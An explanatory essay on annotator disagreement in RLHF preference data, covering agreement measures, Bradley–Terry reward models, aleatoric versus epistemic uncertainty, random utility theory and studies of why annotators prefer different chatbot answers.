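# When annotator disagreement is missing context and when it is irreducible noise

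## Annotation, preference data and how disagreement is measured

Annotation means labelling data so that a machine-learning system can learn from the labels. An annotator might decide whether a comment on a news article is toxic, name the bird in a photograph, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Since the late 2010s, preference comparison has also become central to AI. In this task, people read two answers that a system gave to the same request and choose the better one. Companies that build chatbots use large numbers of these comparisons to shape how their systems reply.

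Annotators often disagree about both toxic comments and chatbot answers. The usual methods treat this disagreement as random noise, assuming that each item has a correct label and some annotators missed it.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. For each prompt, often one that an OpenAI customer had typed, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. The contractors had detailed written instructions and a chat room for questions, but they had to infer what the prompt's writer wanted from the prompt alone, and they could not see where the answer would be used.

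Other projects ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes five- or eight-point scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers often reduce the grades to a plain A or B before training.

### How comparisons train a reward model

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. About an hour of these choices was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without anyone having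 to define one.

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's score increases relative to B's. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

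Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, and 70 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90/10 split gives a gap of 2.2 and a 99/1 split gives 4.6. Because the gap for a 70/30 split is small, training moves the chatbot only slightly towards answers like A.

That calculation uses only the split, so the gap is 0.85 whatever caused the disagreement. Every annotator might find the two answers close and choose A seven times in ten. Or 70 people might always choose A and 30 always choose B. Or everyone might think A is better, but 60 of the 100 clicked at random and half of those clicks landed on B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a formal result that if annotators belong to different types with different preferences, no finite set of pairwise comparisons can reveal the mix of types. Recovering the mix requires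 rankings of three or more answers, and even those don't show why the types differ.

A modeller can assume a cause for the disagreement. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters make some errors even when the choice is obvious. Under that assumption, the same 70/30 split implies a gap of 0.96 instead of 0.85, a modest difference that comes entirely from the assumption.

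In practice, a reward model may never be trained on a split vote. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons because of cost. With one vote per pair, the model can learn a moderate gap between two responses' scores only from conflicting votes on similar pairs.

### Measuring agreement

When several people label the same items, the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is hard to interpret without knowing how often annotators would agree by guessing. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that annotators choosing between two summaries agreed 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers and their hired annotators agreed on 46% of summarization items, compared with 25% for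 guessing. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, these figures are 0.44 and 0.28.

Cohen's kappa makes this correction using the labels that the two annotators actually gave:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement that chance would produce if each annotator kept their own habits (choosing A half the time, say) but paid no attention to the items. Take two annotators who compare 100 pairs of answers:

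| | Second annotator chooses A | Second annotator chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator chooses A | 35 | 15 |
| First annotator chooses B | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 70 pairs, so P_o is 0.7. Each chooses A half the time, so by chance they would both choose A on a quarter of the pairs and both choose B on another quarter, which makes P_e 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 100 comments as toxic, and 5 of those comments are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 comments, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them flagged. Because both label 90% of comments harmless, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44, hardly better than in the example above.

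For graded scales there is a weighted kappa, which penalises a large difference between two ratings more than a small one. Krippendorff's alpha goes further. It works for any number of annotators, for categories or numbers, and for data in which not everybody labelled everything. Its formula starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For two annotators who label every item with plain categories, alpha and kappa are close but not identical, though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, calls them equivalent. Alpha estimates chance disagreement from both annotators' pooled labels, with a small correction for sample size, and is 0.403 for the table above.

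Kappa and alpha describe a whole dataset, whereas label entropy measures how evenly a single item's labels are spread over the options. If a share p_k of the annotators chose option k, the entropy is −Σ p_k log₂ p_k. In bits, the entropy is 0 for a unanimous item, 1 for a 50/50 split, and 0.88 for a 70/30 split.

Researchers often describe agreement scores as "moderate" or "substantial", and one common convention allows only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of published datasets, found that most of the values it collected were below 0.67.

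### The same number from different causes

All of these measures are computed from counts of labels, and different causes of disagreement can produce the same counts. The two annotators with a kappa of 0.4 differed on 30 pairs. They would disagree on about 30 if they had the same preferences but each slipped at random on about 18% of the pairs. They would also disagree on 30 if one took "better" to mean more accurate, the other took it to mean more pleasant to read, and those criteria favored different responses on 30 pairs. The table could also look the same if 30 of the requests left out something about the person asking and the two annotators made different assumptions about it.

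James lists vague instructions, too little training and real subjectivity as possible reasons for low agreement between annotators. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on data for educational AI, similarly lists noise, an ambiguous concept and differences between the raters.

High agreement is no easier to interpret. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how a UCLA research team classified television programmes by how violent they were. The team worked hard to get its coders to agree, and they did, but its scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Such agreement shows that people applied a rule consistently, but not that the rule was sensible.

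### Majority votes and discarded items

The older practice assumes that each item has one true label and tries to recover it. The simplest method is a majority vote. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced a more elaborate model, which *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes as the foundation of a family of later models. It estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, using each to refine the other, so votes from annotators who seem reliable count for more. Annotators who regularly depart from the consensus get high estimated error rates, because the model can represent their disagreement only as error.

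Voting appears to work. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The outvoted labels may have been mistakes, but the same gain would appear if most people, researchers included, held one view and a steady minority held another, because the most common of three labels is more likely than a single label to match the majority view.

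Developers also discard annotations that disagree. The chip company NVIDIA did this with the HelpSteer datasets, which it released for training reward models. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five people rated each answer, only the three closest ratings were kept, and the filtering as a whole removed about half of all annotations. The follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), also dropped samples on which even the closest three were far apart, and reports that kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843. That rise is weak evidence that the data are reliable, because selecting the most similar ratings creates agreement. With two options and five annotators, the three most similar votes would match perfectly even if all five people had tossed coins. The effect is less extreme in HelpSteer, where annotators also graded the strength of their preference, but it is still present. Before any such filtering, *Diverging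 Preferences* (2024) measured weighted kappas of only 0.268 and 0.389 in two preference datasets.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) drops the remaining samples because a large disagreement suggests either that the task was too subjective or that annotators overlooked something important. Pointing out what an annotator overlooked might resolve the disagreement, but it won't settle a question of taste. Both kinds of sample are left out of the reward model's training data.

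A later school, usually called perspectivism, objects to discarding minority labels. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) that an annotator whose label lies far from the average is biased only in the statistical sense. If that annotator belongs to the community a comment is about, and knows things about it that the others do not, the average may be wrong. Perspectivists therefore keep the full spread of labels, or train models to predict how each annotator or group of annotators would respond. Fleisig and colleagues concede that a dataset that keeps every label also keeps the careless ones, and that agreement was the main tool for finding those.

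Kraus and Kroll propose using the type of task to decide whether disagreement is error or should be kept. If annotators count how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document, a deviant answer is a mistake, but if they judge whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own beliefs and experience, and their differences should be kept. This distinction is sensible, but it sorts most disagreement into human error or human diversity, and much of it may be neither. Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works and conclude that models of disagreement focus on who the annotators are and neglect the items and the task, including any information missing from the items.

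### Is coffee good for you?

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot, "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and mental alertness would satisfy many people but would be unacceptable for a user with certain health conditions. The annotator judging the answer does not know which user is asking.

Suppose ten annotators compare two answers to this question. Answer A praises the antioxidants, and answer B opens with a warning about blood pressure. Seven annotators picture a healthy adult and choose A. Three picture somebody with hypertension and choose B. Two annotators picked at random would agree 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. A majority vote records A as the better answer, a strict filter discards the item, and a reward model fitted to the votes gives A a reward 0.85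 higher than B's. A perspectivist would keep all ten labels and might look for the reason for the split in the annotators' backgrounds or values.

Yet the ten annotators may agree about what each kind of person should hear. All of them might choose B if told that the asker has hypertension, and A if told that the asker is in good health. In that case, they disagreed because the question left out the asker's health and they assumed different things about it, not because anyone made a mistake or held an unusual value.

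But the fact might change less than that. One annotator may dislike health warnings whoever is asking, and another may have clicked without reading. How much of the disagreement among annotators would disappear if they had the facts, instructions and time to reflect that they lacked? The answer determines whether the usual division of uncertainty, into a part that more information removes (epistemic) and a part that no information removes (aleatoric), fits human preferences at all.

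## What it means to call disagreement reducible

Uncertainty is called aleatoric when it comes from chance and epistemic when it comes from ignorance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Somebody who speaks no Swahili may be exactly as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary can resolve only their uncertainty about the word, which means head.

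The difference between reducible and irreducible uncertainty matters mainly to someone who can wait, decline to answer or look for more information. Someone who must decide at once faces the same odds either way. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk et al., 2023) describes experiments on active learning, where an algorithm picks the examples that people label next. Picking examples with high epistemic (reducible) uncertainty improved the model more than picking at random, while adding examples with high aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty did not help. A company that buys preference comparisons faces a similar choice. If a missing fact causes a 60/40 split between two answers, adding a sentence to the request might resolve it, but if the split is due to chance, spending more on that pair is a waste.

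### A coin toss can be chance or ignorance

The coin is a poor example of chance, because it obeys the laws of mechanics. Someone who knew its full physical state at the moment of release could predict the result better than by guessing. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that for this person the uncertainty has become epistemic. Gruber and colleagues make the same point about a die. All the uncertainty about the roll is aleatoric when nothing has been measured, and none of it is once every relevant physical quantity has been measured. Only the variables available to the person predicting the roll differ between the two cases.

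Engineers who estimate the risk of failure faced this problem before most machine-learning researchers did. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. They hold that the two terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". Engineers still use this distinction. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treat the two kinds as often coexisting and interacting in a single problem.

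This definition is awkward to apply to annotators because whether their disagreement counts as reducible depends on what the modeller can think of. In the coffee example, a modeller who never considers that the asker's health matters will see no way to reduce the seven-to-three split and will attribute it to chance. A colleague who does consider it will attribute the same split to missing information. Some of the disagreement in preference data has probably been called "noise" only because the modeller didn't think of the context that would reduce it.

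Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a geometric version of the argument. Suppose a model has to separate two classes using one feature, and the classes overlap for some values of that feature. No amount of training data will make predictions certain inside the overlap. Adding a second feature may separate the classes completely, but a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more labeled data to turn the new feature into better predictions. The new feature therefore lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty.

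Quantum randomness may be one real exception. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, agree that a die roll is aleatoric only relative to a coarse model, but they note that in standard quantum mechanics the timing of a radioactive decay is random as a matter of physical law, and no richer model makes it predictable. The word "aleatoric" therefore covers both randomness that physical law makes impossible to remove and randomness that nobody has found a practical way to remove. Nobody has shown that choosing between two chatbot answers involves quantum randomness, so calling annotator disagreement "irreducible" can only mean that the variables and methods people have tried do not reduce it.

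### Two names for many quantities

In machine learning, the two words have also become attached to several different pieces of mathematics. The most widely used formula splits the entropy of a model's prediction like this:

H[p(y)] = E_θ[ H[p(y|θ)] ] + I(y; θ)

Here y is the label and θ is the set of the model's adjustable parameters, about which the model may still be uncertain. The first term on the right, which researchers call aleatoric, is how unpredictable the label would be under each plausible setting of the parameters, averaged over those settings. The second, which they call epistemic, is how much we would expect to learn about the parameters from seeing the label.

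The formula can distinguish between cases that have the same probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a person who knows a coin is fair and a person who knows nothing about its bias will both give heads a probability of one half. For the person who knows the coin is fair, the whole uncertainty of 1 bit is aleatoric. If the other person thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, 0.72 bits are aleatoric and 0.28 are epistemic.

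However, the figure of 0.72 bits is only a guess made before the first toss. If the coin has two heads, the uncertainty that no further tossing could remove is zero. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the same point more generally in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025): when data are limited, the "aleatoric" term only estimates the uncertainty that unlimited data would leave, and the estimate can be very inaccurate. A reward model trained on few requests of some kind could therefore have a large "irreducible" term for a pair of answers on which every annotator would agree.

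They also find that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several quantities that need not be equal. "Aleatoric" can mean the uncertainty left in a model's predictions after unlimited data, the spread in the process that produced the training labels, the spread in the labels used for testing, or the average in the formula above. These quantities can easily differ for preference data. For example, contractors may supply the training labels and a company's own researchers the test labels, and the two groups may split differently on the same pair of answers.

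Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision instead. They define uncertainty as the loss a person should expect after taking the best available action. This is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. The reducible part is how much new data would be expected to lower this uncertainty. To calculate it, a researcher has to specify a loss function, a learning method and a policy for collecting data. They add that nobody has infinite data, so the reduction expected from a particular finite batch is usually more useful than the theoretical split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty.

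This seems the right lesson for annotation, but their notation leaves the inputs to the prediction implicit, and with annotators those inputs are often in dispute. A researcher has to say whether the prediction may use only the request and the two answers, or also the annotator's background or assumptions about the asker.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment can reduce, and they count asking the user a clarifying question as an experiment. They also show that the usual vocabulary is muddled. Hou and colleagues had calculated how much a chatbot's uncertainty falls when a question is clarified, and called that quantity aleatoric because the ambiguity lies in the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that uncertainty cannot be irreducible if a clarification reduces it. The calculation is the same under either label, but a developer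 who reads "aleatoric" may assume the uncertainty is irreducible and never build a feature that asks the user to clarify.

### Splitting the variance

A short piece of probability theory makes it possible to put numbers on these ideas. Let Y be 1 if an annotator prefers answer A and 0 if the annotator prefers B, and let Z be some further variable. The law of total variance states that

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|Z)] + Var(E[Y|Z])

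The first term on the right is the average variance among annotators who share the same value of Z. The second is the variance between the group averages, which statisticians call the part that Z explains.

Suppose a request doesn't reveal how much the asker knows about the subject. Half the annotators imagine a beginner, and 90% of them prefer response A. The other half imagine an expert, and 30% of them prefer A. Overall, 60% prefer A.

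| Imagined asker | Share preferring A | Variance within the group | Squared distance from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 90% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 |
| Expert | 30% | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09 |
| Average | 60% | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The imagined asker explains 0.09 of it, or 37.5%, and 0.15 remains.

For a choice between two options, variance is half the probability that two randomly chosen annotators disagree. In the example, two annotators disagree 48% of the time. The rate is 18% if both imagined a beginner and 42% if both imagined an expert, which averages to 30%. So differences in the imagined asker account for a good part of the disagreement, but annotators who imagined the same asker still disagree often.

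The pooled figure also describes neither group accurately. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60/40 split gives A a score 0.41 higher than B's. Applied to each group separately, the formula would put A 2.2 higher for the annotators who imagined a beginner and B 0.85 higher for those who imagined an expert.

Gruber and colleagues show that a variable can explain part of the variance on average and still make some individual votes harder to predict. Suppose the annotators in the example who imagine an expert instead split 50/50. Overall, 70% of annotators now prefer A, and the variance is 0.21. Among those who imagined an expert, the variance is 0.25, so learning that an annotator belongs to that group makes their vote harder to predict.

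Haußmann and colleagues use the same law with the model's parameters θ in place of Z, and label the average within-group term aleatoric and the between-group term epistemic. Uncertainty about θ shrinks as data accumulate, but the imagined asker varies from one annotator to the next however many votes come in. A reward model trained on a million comparisons, with no information about whom the annotators imagined, would have nearly certain parameters. Its epistemic term would therefore be close to zero, and nearly all of the 0.24 would count as aleatoric, even though asking each annotator whom they imagined would remove 0.09 of it. A developer who relied on the epistemic term to decide where to collect more information would skip this pair of answers.

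The law "explains" variance only in the sense that it describes how votes and imagined askers go together. It does not predict what would happen if the request stated who was asking. Annotators who know the subject well might tend to imagine an expert and also prefer B whoever is asking. In that case, stating that the asker was a beginner would change no votes, and the variance would still be 0.24. Alternatively, the imagined asker could be the only difference between the two groups. Then stating that the asker was a beginner would bring everyone to 90% and the variance down to 0.09. Both situations fit the table, and only an experiment that gives annotators the missing fact can distinguish them.

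Such an experiment could also increase disagreement. If every annotator had wrongly assumed that the asker was a beginner, that shared mistake would have led 90% to prefer A, with a variance of 0.09. Telling them that the asker was an expert might then lower support for A to 30% and raise the variance to 0.21.

### Three things called "more information"

Definitions of epistemic uncertainty refer to "more information" without distinguishing between types of information. With annotators, it can mean collecting more labels of the same kind, recording more variables, or doing something that changes the annotators.

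Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the 60% more precise. Its standard error is about 15 percentage points with 10 annotators, 5 with 100, and 1.5 with 1,000, but the variance of a single vote remains 0.24. In much of machine learning, "reducing epistemic uncertainty" means estimating the split more precisely in this way, without changing it. An uncertain estimate is easy to confuse with a divided population when each item has only three or five votes, because a 3–2 result is compatible with both a nearly unanimous population and an evenly divided one.

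Recording more variables also leaves every vote unchanged. Sixty per cent of the annotators still choose A, but a model that has the imagined asker as an input can predict 90% or 30% depending on who that asker was, and the average variance around its predictions falls to 0.15. Gruber and colleagues discuss applying this to the annotators themselves. Annotators differ in their reliability and general leanings, so a model that includes an effect for each annotator can lower the variance that would otherwise count as aleatoric. But the model must then estimate all those effects, which may require many labels from each person. In the example, splitting 100 votes into two groups of 50 raises the standard error from 5 percentage points for the whole group to 6.5 for the annotators who imagined an expert.

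They also point out that while people are still designing the data collection, it remains open whether uncertainty from an omitted variable is aleatoric. Once the votes are in, if nobody asked whom the annotators imagined, that information is usually lost. An analyst who inherits the dataset may then be right to treat the full 0.24 as irreducible, even though the designer of the labelling form could have reduced it by adding one question.

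A researcher might instead give annotators a missing fact, train them, rewrite their instructions or have them discuss the item. These steps can end a disagreement by changing the votes, whereas a recorded variable would only predict it. But they may also change the quantity the researcher set out to measure.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a useful comparison to estimating the bias of a coin from a series of tosses. The margin of error shrinks as the series grows, but if someone swaps the coin halfway through, the later tosses carry no information about the bias of the original. Giving annotators two days of training may be like swapping the coin. Suppose new instructions tell them always to prefer the shorter answer. Agreement will rise to nearly 100% because anyone can count words, but the annotators will be answering an easier question than the original one, and nobody will have learned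 which answer people prefer.

Supplying a fact about the asker also changes the question annotators answer, though it seems safer than supplying a rule because they are still judging which answer is better. An annotator who learns that the asker has hypertension judges which answer is better for that person, while a chatbot that knows nothing about its user has to choose an answer for whoever might have typed the question. Some researchers may want to measure the changed quantity, such as the preference people would hold after learning the facts and reflecting on them. That is reasonable if they say so and do not present the drop in variance as a gain in accuracy about what the annotators preferred before.

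### When everything is on record

A problem with the idea of reducible disagreement is that all disagreement counts as reducible if the record of context is detailed enough. Suppose a researcher records each annotator's identity, the minute of the judgement, the previous item, the hours of sleep the night before, and so on until no two judgements share the same record. Each judgement is then a group of one, which has no variance, so by the law of total variance the record explains the entire 0.24, even if every annotator tossed a coin.

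Defining reducible disagreement as disagreement that more information would remove is too weak. A long enough record would remove any disagreement, so the aleatoric category would be empty by definition.

Milder forms of the same mistake are easy to make by accident. Sorting 100 votes into 10 groups by something irrelevant, such as the last digit of an order number, will explain about 9% of the variance on average. With 50 groups the figure is about 49%, and with 100 groups it is 100%. For k groups and n votes, the expected share is (k − 1)/(n − 1). Annotation projects often have a lot of information about each item's few labels, so a high share of "explained" disagreement in the data used for fitting means little.

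A useful definition therefore has to put two conditions on the variable. First, someone must be able to observe it with acceptable effort. Gruber and colleagues allow for unrecorded variables that fail this condition, either because they are always unobservable or because observing them would take too much effort. An annotator's exact brain state is one such variable. Second, the variable must help predict new judgements that were not used to fit the model. In the example, predicting a 60% chance of A for every new annotator gives an average squared error of 0.24. Asking each annotator about the imagined asker and predicting 90% or 30% accordingly reduces the error to 0.15. Recording the minute of the judgement does not reduce it, because a new judgement happens in a new minute and the prediction is still 60%.

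An observable variable can still fail if the researcher collects it at the wrong moment. If annotators are asked what sort of asker they had in mind just after choosing A, they may say "a beginner" because A is plainly written for one. Their reply would then only restate the vote. To avoid this, a researcher could ask before showing the two answers or assign the asker at random.

The annotator's identity is a borderline case. It can predict new votes well when the same people keep working on a project, as with InstructGPT's contractors, but it predicts nothing about someone who has just joined. Knowing the annotator's identity also doesn't resolve the disagreement. If one contractor always prefers short answers, a model can learn to predict that contractor's votes, but the contractor will still disagree with everybody else.

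These conditions suggest defining "reducible" relative to a stated step, such as naming the asker. Disagreement is reducible relative to that step if taking it lowers disagreement on new items among annotators from the same pool. The disagreement that remains is residual. An experiment can measure both, and neither depends on what a modeller foresees. One successful step shows that some disagreement was reducible, but a failed step shows only that this step did not work, and nobody can try every possible step. If a claim that disagreement in human preferences is "irreducible" doesn't name a step, no experiment could fully establish it.

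### Random utility

Economists had a version of this argument long before reward models existed. In a random utility model, a person assigns each option a utility and takes the option with the highest. For options A and B,

U_A = v_A + ε_A and U_B = v_B + ε_B

The v terms are the systematic part, which a researcher can estimate, and the ε terms are random. The probability of choosing A is the probability that U_A exceeds U_B, and it depends on the difference v_A − v_B. If the two ε terms are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, this probability is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, with v as the reward score. Anyone who trains a standard reward model is therefore using a random utility model and has to decide what ε stands for.

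One answer, which the economist Charles Manski adopts, is that ε stands for the researcher's ignorance. *More on random utility models with bounded ambiguity* (Manski, 2017) gives the example of a worker who chooses each day between driving and public transport. The worker knows ε and the cost of each option, has some expectation of how long each will take, and picks the better one. The researcher observes the choice and the costs, but not ε or the expected travel times. The worker's decision isn't random, and the probabilities appear because the researcher has only part of the information the worker used.

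Manski's main concern is the expected travel times, and his result bears directly on annotators. Researchers often assume that workers expect the times that a traffic model predicts. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates of what workers value will generally be wrong too. If researchers assume less, they may learn very little from the data. In a simple version of the model, if the researcher cannot say for any group of workers even which option they expect to be faster, the observed choices are compatible with any underlying preference for driving or for public transport, however strong.

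An annotator's assumption about the asker is like the worker's expected travel time. A researcher who doesn't know whom the annotators imagined cannot work out from their votes how much they would like answer A for a beginner or for an expert, even with a larger sample. Manski recommends asking people what they expect, which in annotation would mean asking annotators whom they had in mind.

The other answer is that choice itself varies. Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, traces the model to work that the economist Jacob Marschak published in 1960, some of it with H. D. Block. That work concerned a single person choosing repeatedly from the same options. In Batley's example, the person chooses five times. One option always has a utility of 3. Another has utilities of 1, 4, 1, 4 and 1, so the person chooses it on the second and fourth occasions, and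 its choice probability is two fifths. The person picks the best option every time, but their ranking changes between occasions. Daniel McFadden later reinterpreted the model as a description of many people who each choose once. Batley attributes this to pragmatism, since economists were more interested in markets than in individuals and had data suited to that interest.

The equations are the same on either reading, but the predictions differ when annotators are asked the same question twice. Of the annotators who imagined an expert, 30% preferred A. If 30% of them reliably prefer A and 70% reliably prefer B, nobody will change their vote the second time. If instead each of them has a 30% chance of choosing A on any occasion, 42% will switch.

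A high rate of switching would not prove that choice is truly random. A defender of the ignorance reading can always reply that something about the person changed in the meantime, such as being tired or having just read a very good answer to something else. That reply might be correct, and it is always available for the same reason that a complete record explains every coin toss. The two conditions from the hard case apply here too. If tiredness can be measured and predicts which way people will switch, then some of the switching was reducible. Until someone shows that, it is sensible to treat the switching as chance, and doing so doesn't require a view about free will or physics.

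In practice, ε is probably a mixture. *Dissecting the random component of utility* argues for splitting it into several components of variance, only one of which is stable differences between people. The paper also reviews evidence that the size of ε probably varies between people, within one person, and across times and places. A standard reward model assumes that it is constant, using one formula and one level of noise for every annotator and item.

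That assumption affects the scores. As Batley explains, multiplying all the v and ε terms by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so we can infer a difference in utility from votes only relative to the size of the noise. The gap of 0.85 that a reward model derives from a 70/30 split is a ratio of utility difference to noise. If better instructions or a fuller request halved the spread of the random terms without changing anyone's underlying liking for the two answers, the split would move to about 84/16 and the gap in scores would double to 1.69. A developer comparing the two datasets might conclude that annotators had come to like answer A much more, when they only had to guess less.

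## What annotators disagree about

What could reduce a disagreement depends on its cause, and several research groups have re-examined existing labels to work out why annotators differed. Many start from a scheme Aroyo and Welty published in 2015, which places the cause in the item, the task (its guidelines and available labels) or the annotator. Plain error is often a further category.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, surveyed research on labelling toxic comments and found causes of all these kinds. Different causes call for different remedies:

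| Where the cause lies | Example | Step that might remove the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A comment replies to something the annotator cannot see | Show the conversation |
| Task | The guidelines don't say whether quoting an insult counts as toxic | Add a rule |
| Annotator's knowledge | Some annotators don't know a slang word | Explain the word or recruit people who know it |
| Annotator's opinions | Some annotators mind swearing more than others | None that leaves the question unchanged |
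| Error | An annotator skims a long comment and misses the one insult in it | Ask for a second look |

The boundaries between kinds of disagreement are loose. Zhang and colleagues count missing context as a flaw in the task. They treat only disagreement that comes from differing beliefs and opinions as irreducible, and they want datasets to preserve it, but one of their own examples fits this view poorly. A sports fan may call an insult toxic when it targets the fan's own team and harmless when it targets a rival. More facts about the comment wouldn't change that, but an instruction to ignore team loyalties might, and few developers would want a toxicity filter to learn the fan's view.

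### Why people prefer different chatbot answers

*Diverging Preferences* applies this kind of sorting to preference comparisons, using two datasets for which the researchers had every annotator's individual vote. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair, chose a winner or a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including the contentious ones that NVIDIA left out of its original release. Three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

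A pair counted as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This rule excludes pairs that everyone found nearly equal, where a split vote would mean little. Even so, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

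| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
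| Safety | Whether an answer is safe | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the chatbot should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake in an answer matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a type of database). In one answer, the model described itself as a reliable server, and in the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A sentence about what the user wanted could have settled which was better. A written policy is the natural remedy for disagreements about refusals. It is hard to think of any fact that would settle which of two recipes for refried beans better imitates the poem "Jabberwocky".

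*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most of these disagreements come from "individual predilections" and not from annotators' errors. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the ten causes don't include carelessness. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the chatbots' answers. If an annotator clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short answer, a researcher looking for a cause would probably attribute the disagreement to verbosity. Some disagreements over mistakes in the answers also point to annotator error. An annotator who had missed a false statement would change their vote if someone pointed it out, but one who had noticed it and thought it trivial would not.

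Three of the researchers who wrote the list of causes independently applied it to 50 new pairs from each dataset, and they often disagreed about which causes explained the annotators' disagreement. Their kappas for choosing exactly the same set of causes were 0.59 and 0.58. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

### How reward models score divided pairs

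In principle, a reward model should give similar scores to two answers that split annotators evenly. To test this, the researchers trained reward models on each dataset and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, combined across annotators. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they were divided. When some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, or 85% of the gap on agreed pairs. Even when most annotators called the pair a tie, the gap was 0.86.

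The researchers also tested whether a small gap could predict disagreement. They measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen divided pair as more contentious than a randomly chosen agreed one, where guessing would give 50%. Every standard reward model scored between 40% and 49%, even those trained on all the individual votes instead of the majority's choice.

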